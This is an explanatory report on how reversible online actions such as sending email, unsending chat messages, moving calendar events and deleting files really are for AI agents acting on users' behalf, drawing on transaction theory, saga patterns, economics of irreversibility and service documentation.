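# Nominal versus practical reversibility of online actions

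## What it means to undo an online action

Most online services offer some way to take an action back. Mail programs have undo-send buttons and trash folders, shops accept returns, and banks handle disputes about card payments. People now hand many of these actions to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account on a user's behalf. The user or the company that builds the agent then has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need an approval pause, where the agent stops and waits for the user's consent. The word "undo" covers quite different operations, so a rule that lets the agent act alone wherever an undo exists may not protect anyone.

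If an agent buys running shoes in the wrong size from a shop that accepts returns, the user can print a label, take the parcel to a drop-off point and get the money back some days later, perhaps less the postage. If the same agent emails a list of staff salaries to a client instead of the head of payroll, who has the same first name, the user can click the mail program's recall command, which tries to remove the message from the recipient's mailbox. But even if the recall works, a client who has already opened the message still knows the salaries.

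Both actions are nominally reversible because a service, contract or law offers a way to undo them. An action is practically reversible when undoing it that way would return the people affected to roughly where they were, soon enough to matter and with little expense or effort. The shoe purchase probably qualifies, but the email does not. The residual cost is whatever people have still lost after a successful undo, which may include money, time, disclosed information, trust or opportunity. For the shoes, it is some postage and half an hour. For the email, it is nearly all of the original damage, because the damage was the disclosure of information to someone who did not have it, and the recall only removes a copy.

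Practical reversibility depends on the circumstances as much as on the type of action. A runner who needed shoes for a Saturday race gets little benefit from a refund the following week. A misaddressed email that contains a lunch invitation causes only a moment's embarrassment. Most undo options are also available only for a limited period, called the undo window. This window may last seconds for a sent message and weeks for a pair of shoes. If an agent works overnight, a short window can close before its user wakes up.

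### Hold, restoration and compensation

Behind a button marked "undo", "cancel" or "recall" there is usually one of three mechanisms, and each leaves something different behind.

A hold is a delay before an action takes effect, during which the user can cancel it without a trace. Undo-send buttons often work this way. The mail service keeps the message for some seconds after the user presses "send", and if the user presses "undo" in that time, the message is never sent. A hold also delays messages that contain no mistake, and it doesn't help a user who notices a mistake after the delay ends.

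Restoration returns a record to its earlier state, but it doesn't undo what people did while the record was missing. For example, a file dragged out of the trash folder has its contents intact, but a colleague who couldn't find it may have already spent an hour rebuilding it from memory, leaving two versions.

Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund for a payment or a correction to a wrong announcement. The bank statement still lists the charge alongside the refund, and readers of the announcement have seen the error as well as the correction. Compensation often has its own cost, such as a cancellation fee, and it usually needs another party to cooperate.

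The same button can use different mechanisms at different times. "Cancel order" may act as a hold while the order is in a queue, then as compensation once the parcel is on a van, when the shop can only take the goods back and refund the money. The label may stay the same throughout, so an agent can infer from it that the purchase is reversible in some way, but not which mechanism applies.

### Gray's "real" actions

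Engineers faced this problem long before language models had access to email. Databases needed a way to keep data correct when a crash or mistake interrupted a job. The standard tool is the transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or have no effect. The usual example is a bank transfer, where a debit without the matching credit would leave money missing. The system "commits" a transaction by making the whole group final, and "aborts" it by undoing the partial work.

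In *The Transaction Concept*, Jim Gray (1981) sorted the actions inside a transaction by what an abort must do about them. Some, such as writing to a scratch file, are "unprotected" and don't need to be undone. Ordinary database updates are "protected", meaning the system must be able to undo them, so it logs the old and new values each time it makes a change. To abort, it works through the log and restores the old values. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray said that the undo command in a word processor relies on the same kind of log.

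Gray called the remaining actions "real", meaning that they cannot be undone once done. His examples are a cash dispenser and an airplane wing. A log entry cannot retrieve banknotes that a customer has taken. The system therefore has to postpone a real action: it records the planned action, waits until everything else in the transaction has succeeded, and only then dispenses the cash. This report calls that a hold. Gray illustrated the limits of a log with Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let him reverse his entry but not the killing of the Minotaur.

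Gray listed commitment as a real action. Once a transaction commits, the only way to change its outcome is to run another, which he called a compensating transaction. If an employer has underpaid someone, the remedy is a further payment. Gray compared this with bookkeeping on paper, where accountants never alter an entry. They annotate the error and add a new entry to offset it.

Undoing an aborted transaction also requires that no other transaction has read its changes. Suppose one transaction changes an account balance, another reads the new balance and acts on it, and the first then aborts. Restoring the old balance is no longer enough, because the second transaction relied on a balance that was never committed, and it may already have committed its own changes. Database systems prevent this by hiding unfinished changes, typically with locks that make other readers wait. An agent on the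 open web has no such lock, so it cannot stop a client from reading an email while the user decides whether to retract it.

Gray described an ordinary case that his own scheme could not handle. A travel agent books flights, a rental car and hotel rooms, and then the customer cancels the trip. The customer considers the whole trip one transaction, but the airline has already committed its booking as a separate transaction, so the travel agent cannot abort it and can only request a cancellation. Gray proposed that every completed step return the name and details of its compensating transaction, so that the system always has a list of what it must do to unwind the trip. Where no automatic compensation would work, the system would send a message asking a human for help as a last resort.

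### Sagas and the booking that fails halfway

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) generalized the travel agent's problem. Their immediate concern was performance, because a long transaction holds database resources and delays short ones. They proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a "saga", so that other work can run between them. The system guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions run to amend the steps that were completed.

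A saga has steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ that may need undoing has a compensating step Cᵢ. If all goes well, the system runs T₁ to Tₙ. If it has to give up after Tⱼ, it runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

An older edition of Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a design guide for developers of cloud software, has an itinerary that fits the scheme. A customer in Seattle wants to visit London and Paris. Suppose that the last step fails because the Paris hotel is full, and that the customer gives up on the trip:

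| Booking step | Result | Compensating step | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁: flight Seattle–London | booked | C₁: cancel the flight | fourth |
| T₂: flight London–Paris | booked | C₂: cancel the flight | third |
| T₃: flight Paris–Seattle | booked | C₃: cancel the flight | second |
| T₄: hotel in London | reserved | C₄: cancel the room | first |
| T₅: hotel in Paris | fails | none needed | – |

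A customer can still lose money even if every compensating step in the table succeeds. The current edition of Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that cancelling a flight might not bring a complete refund, and that compensation in general does not necessarily return the data to its starting state. Copying the old data back over the new would not solve this, because it would overwrite whatever other customers had booked in the meantime.

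The guide relaxes the strict reverse order, since some steps can run in parallel and it may be wise to repair the most sensitive records first. Compensation can itself fail, so the guide says the system should record its progress and make each step safe to repeat. The guide also questions the premise of the table. A traveller who has three flights but no room in one city would probably prefer a different hotel to losing the whole trip. Automatically unwinding the saga would be correct but unwelcome, so Microsoft leaves that decision to the customer. Steps that nobody can meaningfully compensate should come after all the critical checks, which is also Gray's advice for the cash dispenser.

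Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the saga idea to AI agents whose users change their minds mid-task. They distinguish the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the world. They call an action a on the world reversible if doing a and then some inverse action a⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state, as when an agent cancels a ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost of compensation is prohibitive.

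From this they prove that a conflicting compensable action carries a cost no algorithm can avoid. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it is more a clarification than a discovery, but it is useful for showing what can be changed. Better planning cannot retrieve a delivered email, so developers can lower the cost only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for instance by adding a cancellation function or leaving the step that cannot be undone until last.

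Another of their examples of compensation, following an email with a correction, works only for some mistakes. A correction repairs a message that gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it does nothing for the salary list, which was accurate but went to the wrong person. Whether an email is compensable therefore depends on what went wrong with it, so it can't be determined in advance by labeling the "send" tool.

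The confusion between an agent's own history and the world's also affects the interfaces people use to supervise agents. Many tools let users roll an agent back to a "checkpoint". *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, on the principle that "a checkpoint is not time travel". In its example, a project briefing moves by a day, so the calendar entry and team announcement must change, but a settled flight booking must stay as it is. In a study, 37 participants reported more control over recovery and more trust with this interface than with a conversational one, with the agent's results held the same. These findings concern participants' perceptions and don't show that they lost less.

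### An email store with a rewind button

Bookings pass between a few companies, but email also involves a reader, who may look at a record at any moment and draw conclusions from it. Aaron Brown and David Patterson at the University of California, Berkeley, faced this difficulty when they built a mail server whose operators could undo their own mistakes.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, had in mind an administrator who sets up a spam filter wrongly and discovers days later that it has been discarding good mail. Restoring last week's backup would fix the filter and lose a week of messages. Their system instead works in three stages:

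1. Rewind: it returns the whole server, operating system included, to a stored snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the filter, or makes any other change.
3. Replay: the system repeats everything that users and outside senders did since then, this time on the repaired server.

Replay works because a program in front of the server has recorded what each request was meant to do ("delete this message") rather than which bytes it changed on a disk. The mail that the bad filter threw away arrives again, and the good filter lets it through.

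Messages that a user has already read cause trouble, because a stricter filter may now remove them or change their text. To detect this, the system keeps a compact fingerprint of what each user originally saw and compares it with what the user would see after replay. New messages don't count as a problem, since the repair was meant to produce them. If something the user had seen is missing or different, the system puts a message in the mailbox that apologises, describes the change and gives the reason for it. This message compensates the user, because the repair can restore the record but can't undo what the user has read.

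Decisions that users made based on what they read are even harder to handle. A user may have deleted a message because of its content, which has since changed. In that case, the system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets her decide again. The designers preferred to create a little extra tidying-up rather than destroy something valuable because of a choice that may no longer make sense.

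Their server also uses a hold when a configuration error causes it to reject incoming mail. It delays the final rejection notice, typically by four hours, and sends the outside sender a preliminary notice that delivery has failed and the server will try again. If an operator finds and fixes the error in that time, the message goes through. Once the final notice has gone out, the system does not deliver the message on replay, because the sender may have telephoned instead or written to somebody else.

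Brown and Patterson showed that undo required manageable amounts of time and storage. With 10,000 simulated users, a rewind took just under ten minutes, and they estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk would hold about three weeks of recorded requests, so the undo window depended partly on disk space. They left studies of how people react to changes in their mail for later. They expected users to accept the changes if the explanation was good enough, because users already put up with virus filters that replace attachments with a notice. They also did not attempt to unsend email on the Internet, which they regarded as the most challenging of users' problems. Even on their own server, which they controlled down to the operating system, they could not take back a message that somebody had already read.

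### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn these lessons into conditions that a developer can check for an agent's tools. An action permits exact restoration only if:

- somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action;
- the actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention;
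- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the condition about records but fail the others. For example, it can show that a customer's address used to be different when the agent has no right to edit the address and a courier is already on the way to the new one. The condition about authority can fail because giving an agent permission to take an action does not automatically give it permission to reverse that action. An agent with access to a mail account can send a stranger a message but cannot remove it from their inbox, and an agent with a stored card can pay a shop, but only the shop can issue a refund.

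The misdirected salary email fails two conditions on this list, authority and disclosure. More surprisingly, the shoe purchase fails too, because only the shop can return the money and it has already acted on the order by packing and shipping it. Yet returning the shoes is the standard example of a mistake that does little harm. Exact restoration is therefore stricter than practical reversibility, which requires only that people end up roughly where they were. For actions like the shoe purchase, Waghmare and Sufi allow compensation that leaves a limited difference, provided the person concerned accepts it. They add that a refund or delete function is not by itself evidence that the difference is limited. These distinctions underlie the five-class scale they propose for agent tools.

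Restoring the exact original state can also do harm. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an edit to a text file, in some cases after another writer had made a later change. Copying back the saved original reproduced the starting text perfectly but erased the other writer's work. A more careful method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the edit. The third method merged the versions, which preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. Similarly, in a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look just as it had before, but also deleted a row that somebody had since added to the table.

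Some operations that seemed to reverse an action perfectly also left small traces. In SQLite, a common database program, creating a certain kind of table and then deleting it leaves behind an empty internal table. Few people would mind, but the database is not exactly as it was before, and somebody has to judge that the difference is harmless. These were all small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so they show ways an undo can go wrong but not how often it does.

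### Irreversibility as a matter of cost

If nearly every undo leaves some residue, simply dividing actions into reversible and irreversible is not very useful. Economists and lawyers reached a similar conclusion in environmental disputes over whether to build on land that nobody could later return to its natural state. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, treated such decisions as choices under uncertainty. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, summarises the case they analysed as one in which information about the consequences of development arrives over time whether or not anybody builds. Preservation then has extra value because whoever waits can still use that information, which strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development.

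Economists call the extra amount quasi-option value. An OECD chapter defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn something.

Suppose an agent can buy a $200 air ticket today for a meeting that has a 70% chance of going ahead. The trip is worth $300 to the user if the meeting happens and nothing if it does not. With a non-refundable ticket, the expected gain is 0.7 × 300 − 200, or $10, so buying looks slightly worthwhile. If the airline will instead hold the seat at the same price, free of charge, until the organiser confirms the meeting, the user can buy only if the meeting is on, and the expected gain rises to 0.7 × (300 − 200), or $70. The hold is worth $60 to her, even though there is a 70% chance that she will end up buying the ticket.

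Between those extremes lies a ticket that she can cancel for a fee. Write p for the probability that the meeting happens, b for what the trip is worth, c for the fare and f for the amount she loses on cancelling. The expected gain is

p(b − c) − (1 − p)f.

With no fee, the formula gives $70, the same as for the free hold. With a $40 fee it gives $58, and with a fee equal to the whole fare it gives $10, the same as for the non-refundable ticket. All the tickets with a fee below the full fare are nominally reversible, but the formula gives them quite different values, depending on the size of the residual cost and the chance that she will have to pay it.

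If no news about the meeting will arrive before the hold expires, the hold has no value, because the user would make the same choice at the end as at the beginning. Likewise, pausing to ask for her approval has option value only if she may know something the agent doesn't. Asking "Is this the right size?" can bring out something the agent didn't know, while asking her to approve a flight on a date she has just specified mostly takes up her attention.

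In *Irreversibility* (2010), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein starts from the observation that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only flows one way. His working paper *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon when he could have worked, and who can never get that afternoon back. Delay also causes irreversible losses. If a government holds up an oil project for five years, nobody can use the oil in the years when it would have been available, and if an agent waits until evening for approval, the cheap seat may be gone. So knowing that something will be lost forever is not enough to decide whether to act or wait.

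Sunstein finds two more useful meanings in the word "irreversible". One is option value, which justifies paying a premium to keep choices open. The other concerns losses that differ in kind from anything offered in exchange, such as the extinction of a species. He argues that a single monetary scale misdescribes these losses. He does not consider them infinitely large, since people do accept risks of them for a price.

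Both meanings apply to the two mistakes at the start. A returned pair of shoes fits the formula above well, since people trade things like postage and a trip to the drop-off point against money every day. The salary list fits it badly because the employees have lost the privacy of their pay, and an apology or even a payment is a different kind of good. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier position, and also when something can be done but is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never be able to know whether it is enough. An agent is often in the outsider's position. It can check that a refund has arrived or that a recall command has run, but it can't look up whether the employees feel that the matter is closed.

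## Taking back messages and posts

Mail and chat services take messages back either by holding them before delivery or by deleting them afterwards. How much deletion helps depends largely on how quickly people see their messages.

### Gmail's undo send

Gmail briefly delays sending a message after the user clicks "Send". Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* explains that a "Message sent" notice appears at the bottom left of the screen with an "Undo" option. The notice is premature, since Gmail has not yet sent the message. The user can set the delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. "Undo" works only during the delay, and the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* tells the university's Gmail users that there is no other way to recall an email.

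A thirty-second window to cancel a sent email is useful to a person who notices a missing attachment just after clicking, but less useful for an agent's mistakes. An agent that has confused two people with the same first name will probably still confuse them half a minute later, unless it uses the delay to check the address against new information. The user could catch the error only if she is watching.

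The hold may not apply to an agent's mail. Google's instructions cover the browser and the Gmail app, where a person can click the notice, as could an agent that operates a browser. A developer whose agent sends mail through a programming interface would need to test for a delay before relying on one.

### Outlook's recall

Microsoft's mail program, Outlook, offers different mechanisms for different accounts. According to Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message*, people with personal accounts can delay their mail by 5 or 10 seconds but cannot recall it afterwards. People with work or school accounts can recall a message after delivery, which works as follows:

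1. The sender opens the message in the "Sent Items" folder and chooses "Recall Message".
2. Outlook creates a second message, the recall request, for the same recipients.
3. Microsoft's cloud mail service, Exchange Online, intercepts the request and tries to delete the original permanently from each recipient's mailbox.
4. If it cannot reach a mailbox, it keeps trying for up to 24 hours.
5. The sender receives a link to a report, usually within 30 seconds, that lists the result for each recipient.

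The recall works only if the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation and the recipient's mailbox is in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives privacy and legal reasons for not deleting mail from other organisations' mailboxes. The salary list that went to a client therefore cannot be recalled, though a recall could have worked if the list had gone to the wrong colleague.

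Some copies of a recalled message survive even inside the organisation. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that the service can delete a copy that a mailbox forwarded automatically to another mailbox in the organisation, but not one that a recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule. If the organisation is preserving a recipient's mail for a lawsuit, the recalled message still appears in searches for evidence.

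Microsoft rebuilt Outlook's message recall feature in 2023 because the old version often failed. The old version worked only if the recipient had Outlook for Windows open, and it could remove only unread messages from the inbox. Office 365 IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) cites Microsoft figures of 800,000 recall attempts a day and a 40% success rate. Microsoft reports a success rate above 90% for the new version, based on several months of use by its own employees.

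The higher success rate overstates how much better the new version is at preventing disclosure. A recall counts as successful if the message is gone from the mailbox, and the new version can also delete messages that people have already read, which Microsoft lists among the reasons for the higher rate. Some of the additional successes are therefore recalls that came too late to stop the recipient from reading the message, and the published figure doesn't separate them out.

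Deleting a message after somebody has read it can still limit the damage. A colleague who has glanced at a list of two hundred salaries may remember three of them, and once the list is gone she can't look up the others or forward the file. Deleting a one-line message such as "We are letting Daniel go on Friday" achieves much less, because the reader will remember all of it.

An agent can also be misled about which messages can be recalled and whether a recall worked. Outlook can recall read messages as well as unread ones, unless an administrator has turned that off, but its dialog still has a notice that only unread messages can be recalled, which Microsoft describes as no longer accurate. The log that administrators use to trace mail shows the recall request as "Failed" whether or not the recall succeeded, because the service discards the request after processing it. The real result is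 in the details of a separate log entry, so an agent that checked only the status could report failure every time.

By default, a recalled message in Exchange Online disappears without explanation. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) reports that this confused some people who had already read the message, so administrators can now have the service notify either every recipient or only those who had read it. Brown and Patterson's mail server also explained such changes, but there an operator was repairing a mistake in the server's setup. Senders who recall a message are withdrawing their own words, and they often prefer that recipients not be told.

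The same update introduced a maximum age for recallable messages, 365 days by default, which administrators can set anywhere between 5 minutes and 10 years. A recall after eleven months may help clear old data out of mailboxes, but it can hardly prevent anyone from learning what the message said.

### Unsending a chat message

Apple's iMessage has a much shorter undo window of 2 minutes, according to the Apple *iPhone User Guide*. Unlike Gmail, iMessage delivers the message immediately, and unsending it removes it from the recipient's device. A note in both people's conversations shows that the sender unsent a message.

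When a sender unsends an iMessage, the original stays in the conversation on any recipient's device that runs software older than iOS 16 or its equivalents, and Apple warns the sender that the recipient may still see it. Senders cannot unsend SMS, MMS or RCS messages at all. An agent that uses the Messages app for all of a user's contacts can therefore take back its messages to some people but not to others.

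Apple also lets the sender edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes. This works well for correcting a wrong address or a typo, but not for removing a secret, because both people can tap "Edited" and read the earlier versions. An agent asked to "fix" a message that disclosed too much would need to unsend it, but after two minutes it can only edit.

WhatsApp has repeatedly extended the time users have to delete a sent message for everyone. The limit was seven minutes when the feature was introduced in 2017 (MacRumors, 2017) and rose to one hour, eight minutes and 16 seconds the next year (Android Authority, 2018). It is now 60 hours (Palat, *WhatsApp lets you delete a message on Web*). This is about 500 times the original limit, but the extra time gives recipients no reason to read messages later.

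Recipients of a deleted WhatsApp message see the note "This message was deleted" in its place, according to Morgan's *WhatsApp tips and tricks*. Palat says that photos and videos an iPhone has automatically saved to the recipient's library stay there. The security company Bitdefender says that deletion does not remove content from backups, screenshots or notifications. WhatsApp's support article, as MacRumors quoted it in 2017, warned that recipients might see the message before it was deleted or if the deletion failed.

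The note that a message was deleted can itself cause problems. It hardly matters if an agent sends a stranger someone else's restaurant booking and then deletes the message. But if the agent sends a business partner a draft complaint about her work and then deletes it, she can see that something is missing and may ask about it. The user then has to tell her what was in the message, lie or refuse to answer.

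Steele (2026) reports in *WhatsApp catches up to Google Messages with scheduling* that WhatsApp users can now schedule messages between 10 minutes and 14 days ahead. If users can cancel a scheduled message before it is sent, they have far longer to change their minds than Gmail's hold allows.

Workplace chat raises similar problems, with more people reading. Slack, a chat service for teams, lets desktop users unsend a message within 15 seconds, which removes it from the channel and returns the text to the message box. According to Slack's *Edit or delete messages*, the user must also have stayed in the conversation and left the message box empty. An agent that posts an update and moves straight on to the next channel can no longer unsend it. It can still delete the message, unless the workspace's owners have restricted deletion, but the deletion is permanent, so the agent should keep its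 own copy if it may need the text again.

Removing a message from a channel does not remove copies that have already been sent elsewhere. Zulip's *Edit or delete a message*, the help page of another team chat program, warns that people may have received the message by email or mobile notification even if nobody was online when it was sent. Anyone who received it may also have copied it. By default, Zulip keeps deleted messages for 30 days, and a server administrator can restore them during that time.

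Zulip's page recommends that anyone who has posted a password by mistake consider changing it, whether or not they delete the message. Changing the password makes the disclosed one useless, no matter how many people have read it. The same approach works for a door code or a video meeting link, but not for salaries, a medical diagnosis or an opinion about a colleague, which the user can't replace. An agent might check whether it can make the content useless before checking whether it can unsend the message.

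### Posts, quotations and regret

A public post has no fixed list of recipients. The author can delete it from her page, but other people may have quoted it, taken a screenshot or saved it in an archive, and she usually cannot find out who they are. She also cannot send a correction to everyone who saw the original, since a later post may reach a different audience.

A deleted post can survive in copies that other people have already made. *Tweets Are Forever*, a 2013 study by Hazim Almuhimedi and colleagues, examined 1.6 million deleted tweets, collected in one week from about 292,000 users of Twitter (now X). The researchers could analyse the tweets because they already had copies when users deleted them. The deleted tweets differed from the surviving ones in some respects, including the software used to post them and the emotional words in them, but were much alike in others.

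A deletion doesn't necessarily mean regret. Deleting a tweet to correct its spelling leaves the same trace in the data as deleting one that insulted an employer. The 1.6 million deletions show that people often delete posts, but not how many of those posts did harm or how many deletions prevented harm.

Yang Wang and colleagues studied regret on Facebook in *I regretted the minute I pressed share* (2011), using interviews, diaries and surveys involving 569 American users. People regretted posts that dealt with sensitive topics, expressed strong sentiment, contained lies or revealed secrets. Some had written while angry or drunk. Others had misjudged how their friends would take a post, or had reached people they didn't mean to reach. A few of the incidents ended relationships or led to people losing their jobs. The researchers set out to collect regrets, so their study is better evidence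 of how regrettable posts come about than of how common they are.

An agent can easily misjudge an audience. It may not know that a user's manager follows her account, or that a joke between two friends would offend a third. These mistakes are hard for the agent to notice afterwards because nothing in the text itself is wrong. The first sign may be an angry reply, and by then the post has already had its effect.

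### How quickly people see and answer messages

A messaging service will accept an attempt to delete a sent message if it comes within the undo window, but the deletion prevents disclosure only if it also comes before the recipient first sees the message. WhatsApp can extend the window from seven minutes to 60 hours by changing a setting, but how soon the message is seen depends on the recipient.

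Phones make T short. Pielot, Church and de Oliveira (2014), in *An in situ study of mobile phone notifications*, followed 15 phone users for a week, using an app to log the notifications on each phone. Participants received an average of 63.5 notifications a day, mostly from messaging apps and email, and typically viewed them within minutes, even when the phone was in silent mode. Fifteen people are too few for precise estimates, but the logs come from ordinary use and don't depend on participants' memory.

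A notification can show the first lines of a message on a locked screen, and if the message is short, those lines may include the important part. The recipient may read them without opening the app, so the service may still list the message as unread. An agent therefore can't treat "unread" as proof that nobody knows what the message said.

Far more data exist on email replies. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) analysed several months of Yahoo Mail, covering 2 million users and 16 billion emails. To study conversations between real people, it selected 1.3 million pairs in which each person had replied to the other at least five times. The most common reply time was two minutes. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes, and more than 90% within a day. The average was about 19 hours (1,157 minutes) because a few replies took a very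 long time.

People normally read an email before they answer it, so these figures limit how long the messages could have stayed unread. Among messages that eventually got a reply, no more than half could still have been unread after 47 minutes, and fewer than a tenth after a day. The true shares are probably lower, because many people read a message and answer it later.

The study leaves out unanswered messages. Recipients read some of these and not others, so the limits do not carry over to them. The pairs also knew each other well enough to exchange messages repeatedly, and a stranger might take longer to reply. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their data.

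A sender does not necessarily have more time to take back an email when the recipient is busy. Kooti and colleagues found that when people received more emails in a day, they answered a smaller share of them and wrote shorter replies, but replied as quickly as before or even faster. Replies also sped up over the course of a conversation, except for the last one. An agent may therefore have less time to correct a mistake made in the middle of an active conversation than one made in the opening message.

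Messages that arrived at night or on weekends got slower replies. This partly helps an agent that works overnight, because the recipient may be asleep along with the user. In the morning, though, the user has to retract a mistaken message before the recipient reads it, which is harder when a client three time zones to the east starts the day three hours earlier.

Gmail's longest hold is a quarter of the most common reply time in the Yahoo data, so it usually ends before the recipient has done anything. It is reliable, but only for senders who act within 30 seconds. Apple's 2-minute window overlaps with the period in which people start to see their messages. WhatsApp's 60-hour window covers that period and more than two days after it, when most deletions probably remove something the recipient has already seen. The long window is still useful in the occasional case where the recipient has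 been offline, such as on a plane or with a dead phone.

### An email sent at 09:00:00

Suppose an agent is negotiating a sale by email. At 09:00 it clicks "Send" on a message to the client. The message quotes from an internal note, including the lowest price the user would accept. Gmail's Undo Send is set to its longest delay, 30 seconds. The user is in a meeting until 10:00 with her phone in her bag.

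At 09:00:20 Gmail still has the message, which it sends ten seconds later. Until then, clicking "Undo" would stop it, and the client would never know. But the user doesn't know there is anything to stop, so she can reverse it only in name. The agent could stop it if it compared the outgoing text with the internal note during the delay and recognised the price.

At 09:02:00 the email has been in the client's inbox for a minute and a half. Gmail's hold is over, and Gmail has no recall feature. Outlook's recall would not have helped, because the client works for another company. If the user left her meeting now to write to or call the client, she might reach him before he opened the email. She would have to ask him not to read it, which depends on his goodwill and may make him curious.

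At 10:00:00 the user sees what happened. In the Yahoo data, more than half of all replies had arrived by this point. Even if the client hasn't answered, he may have read the price and passed it to his manager. A correction can't make him forget it, and the user's best remaining option may be to change what she is selling so that the old price no longer applies.

If the email had only given the wrong delivery date, she could have corrected it at 10:00 with very little harm to herself, as long as the client had not yet arranged anything around the date.

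The channel matters too. The table compares what the user or her agent could do if the message had gone out by other routes, assuming default settings and up-to-date software:

| Route | After 20 seconds | After 2 minutes | After 1 hour | What may remain after a successful undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 30-second delay | stop it | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Outlook, to a colleague in the same organisation | recall it | recall it | recall it | what the colleague read, copies forwarded by hand |
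| iMessage | unsend it | unsend it, at the last moment | nothing | a note in both conversations, what the recipient read |
| WhatsApp | delete it for everyone | delete it for everyone | delete it for everyone | a deletion note, saved photos, screenshots |
| Slack, on a desktop | delete it | delete it | delete it | emailed or mobile notifications, copies |

Gmail has the shortest undo window in the table, but it is the only service where a successful undo leaves nothing behind. A developer who ranked these services by how long their undo lasts would put Gmail last, but an agent that checks its own messages immediately after sending them would be safest there.

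### Calendar invitations and sharing notices

Some actions send messages as a side effect. When an agent changes a calendar event that has guests, the calendar program usually emails them. Changing the event back restores it exactly, but the first email stays in the guests' inboxes, and the program often sends a second one.

Suppose an agent moves a meeting of 40 people from Tuesday to Wednesday by mistake, and moves it back ten minutes later. The calendar is correct again, but the guests have received 80 notices. If each notice takes half a minute to read and check, the group has lost 40 minutes. A guest who saw only the first notice may also have promised the Tuesday slot to someone else.

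The user may be able to suppress the second notice. This saves the guests' attention but leaves them with an email that gives the wrong day and no explanation of why their calendars disagree with it. The second notice is therefore a necessary part of the undo, even though it takes up more of their attention. Microsoft faced much the same choice with recalled emails that disappeared without any notice to the recipient.

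Invitations can also disclose information. If an agent invites the whole department to an event called "Redundancy meeting with Daniel", deleting the event will clear it from their calendars. But the cancellation notice typically repeats the title, so people who overlooked the invitation may learn of the meeting from the notice.

Sharing a document gives the user somewhat more control. If the agent shares a folder with the wrong person, the service will usually email that person a link. The user can withdraw access so the link no longer opens the folder. The email still shows the folder's name and who shared it, and the recipient may already have downloaded files. But if the recipient hasn't followed the link yet, withdrawing access protects the contents. If the agent had attached the same files to an email, the user would have had no way to withdraw access to them.

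Some actions send notifications as a by-product, which makes it harder to label an agent's tools as reversible or irreversible in advance. Waghmare and Sufi treat an action as irreversible if it is meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if someone can later delete the stored message. If the notification is only incidental to another change, they classify the action by whether that change is recoverable. Sending an email would therefore require a pause for approval, but moving a meeting would not require one just because it sends notices.

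This convention keeps an agent from stopping at every calendar edit, but it gives the wrong answer for Daniel's meeting, where the notice does the harm. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as incidental. In an AI-assisted check of 148 tool ratings, Sufi gave 67 tools a more severe class than the draft list had, and the paper attributes the differences partly to assumptions about outside observation. Sufi was the only reviewer and is one of the paper's two authors, so the check can't establish which ratings are right. A developer could avoid part of the dispute by having the agent check who will receive the notice and what its title and text would tell them.

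## Restoring deleted mail, files and records

Unlike a misdirected message, which does harm by arriving, a deletion does harm by leaving people without something they need. Restoration can repair most of that harm if a complete copy still exists and someone retrieves it soon enough. An agent that deletes the wrong folder and restores it five minutes later has probably harmed nobody, but if nobody notices the deletion for six weeks, the folder may be unrecoverable.

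### How a trash folder works

When a user deletes a file in an online service, the service usually keeps the file and marks it as deleted, which programmers call a "soft delete". The marker hides the file from its old folder and starts a retention period. If the user restores the file during that period, the service removes the marker and the file reappears with its contents intact. Otherwise the service eventually purges the file, erasing the stored copy.

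The table gives the default periods from Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, Google's help page on deleted Drive files, Microsoft's *Restore files deleted from your OneDrive* and Notion's *Delete & restore content*. Drive and OneDrive store files, and Notion is a workspace where teams share pages and databases.

| Service | Time in the trash | Who can still restore the item afterwards |
|---|---|---|
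| Gmail | 30 days | in an organisation, an administrator, for 25 days |
| Google Drive | 30 days | in an organisation, an administrator, for 25 days |
| OneDrive, personal account | 30 days | nobody |
| OneDrive, work or school account | 93 days | not the user |
| Notion | 30 days | on the Enterprise plan, a workspace owner, for 30 days |

An agent with access to one person's account can use the trash but not the administrator's recovery tools. According to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, an administrator must restore everything the user purged between two dates rather than choose individual files, and a large amount of data may take several days to reappear. The user must then share the files again with everyone who had access. For mail, an administrator cannot recover drafts, spam or deleted labels, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted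 email*.

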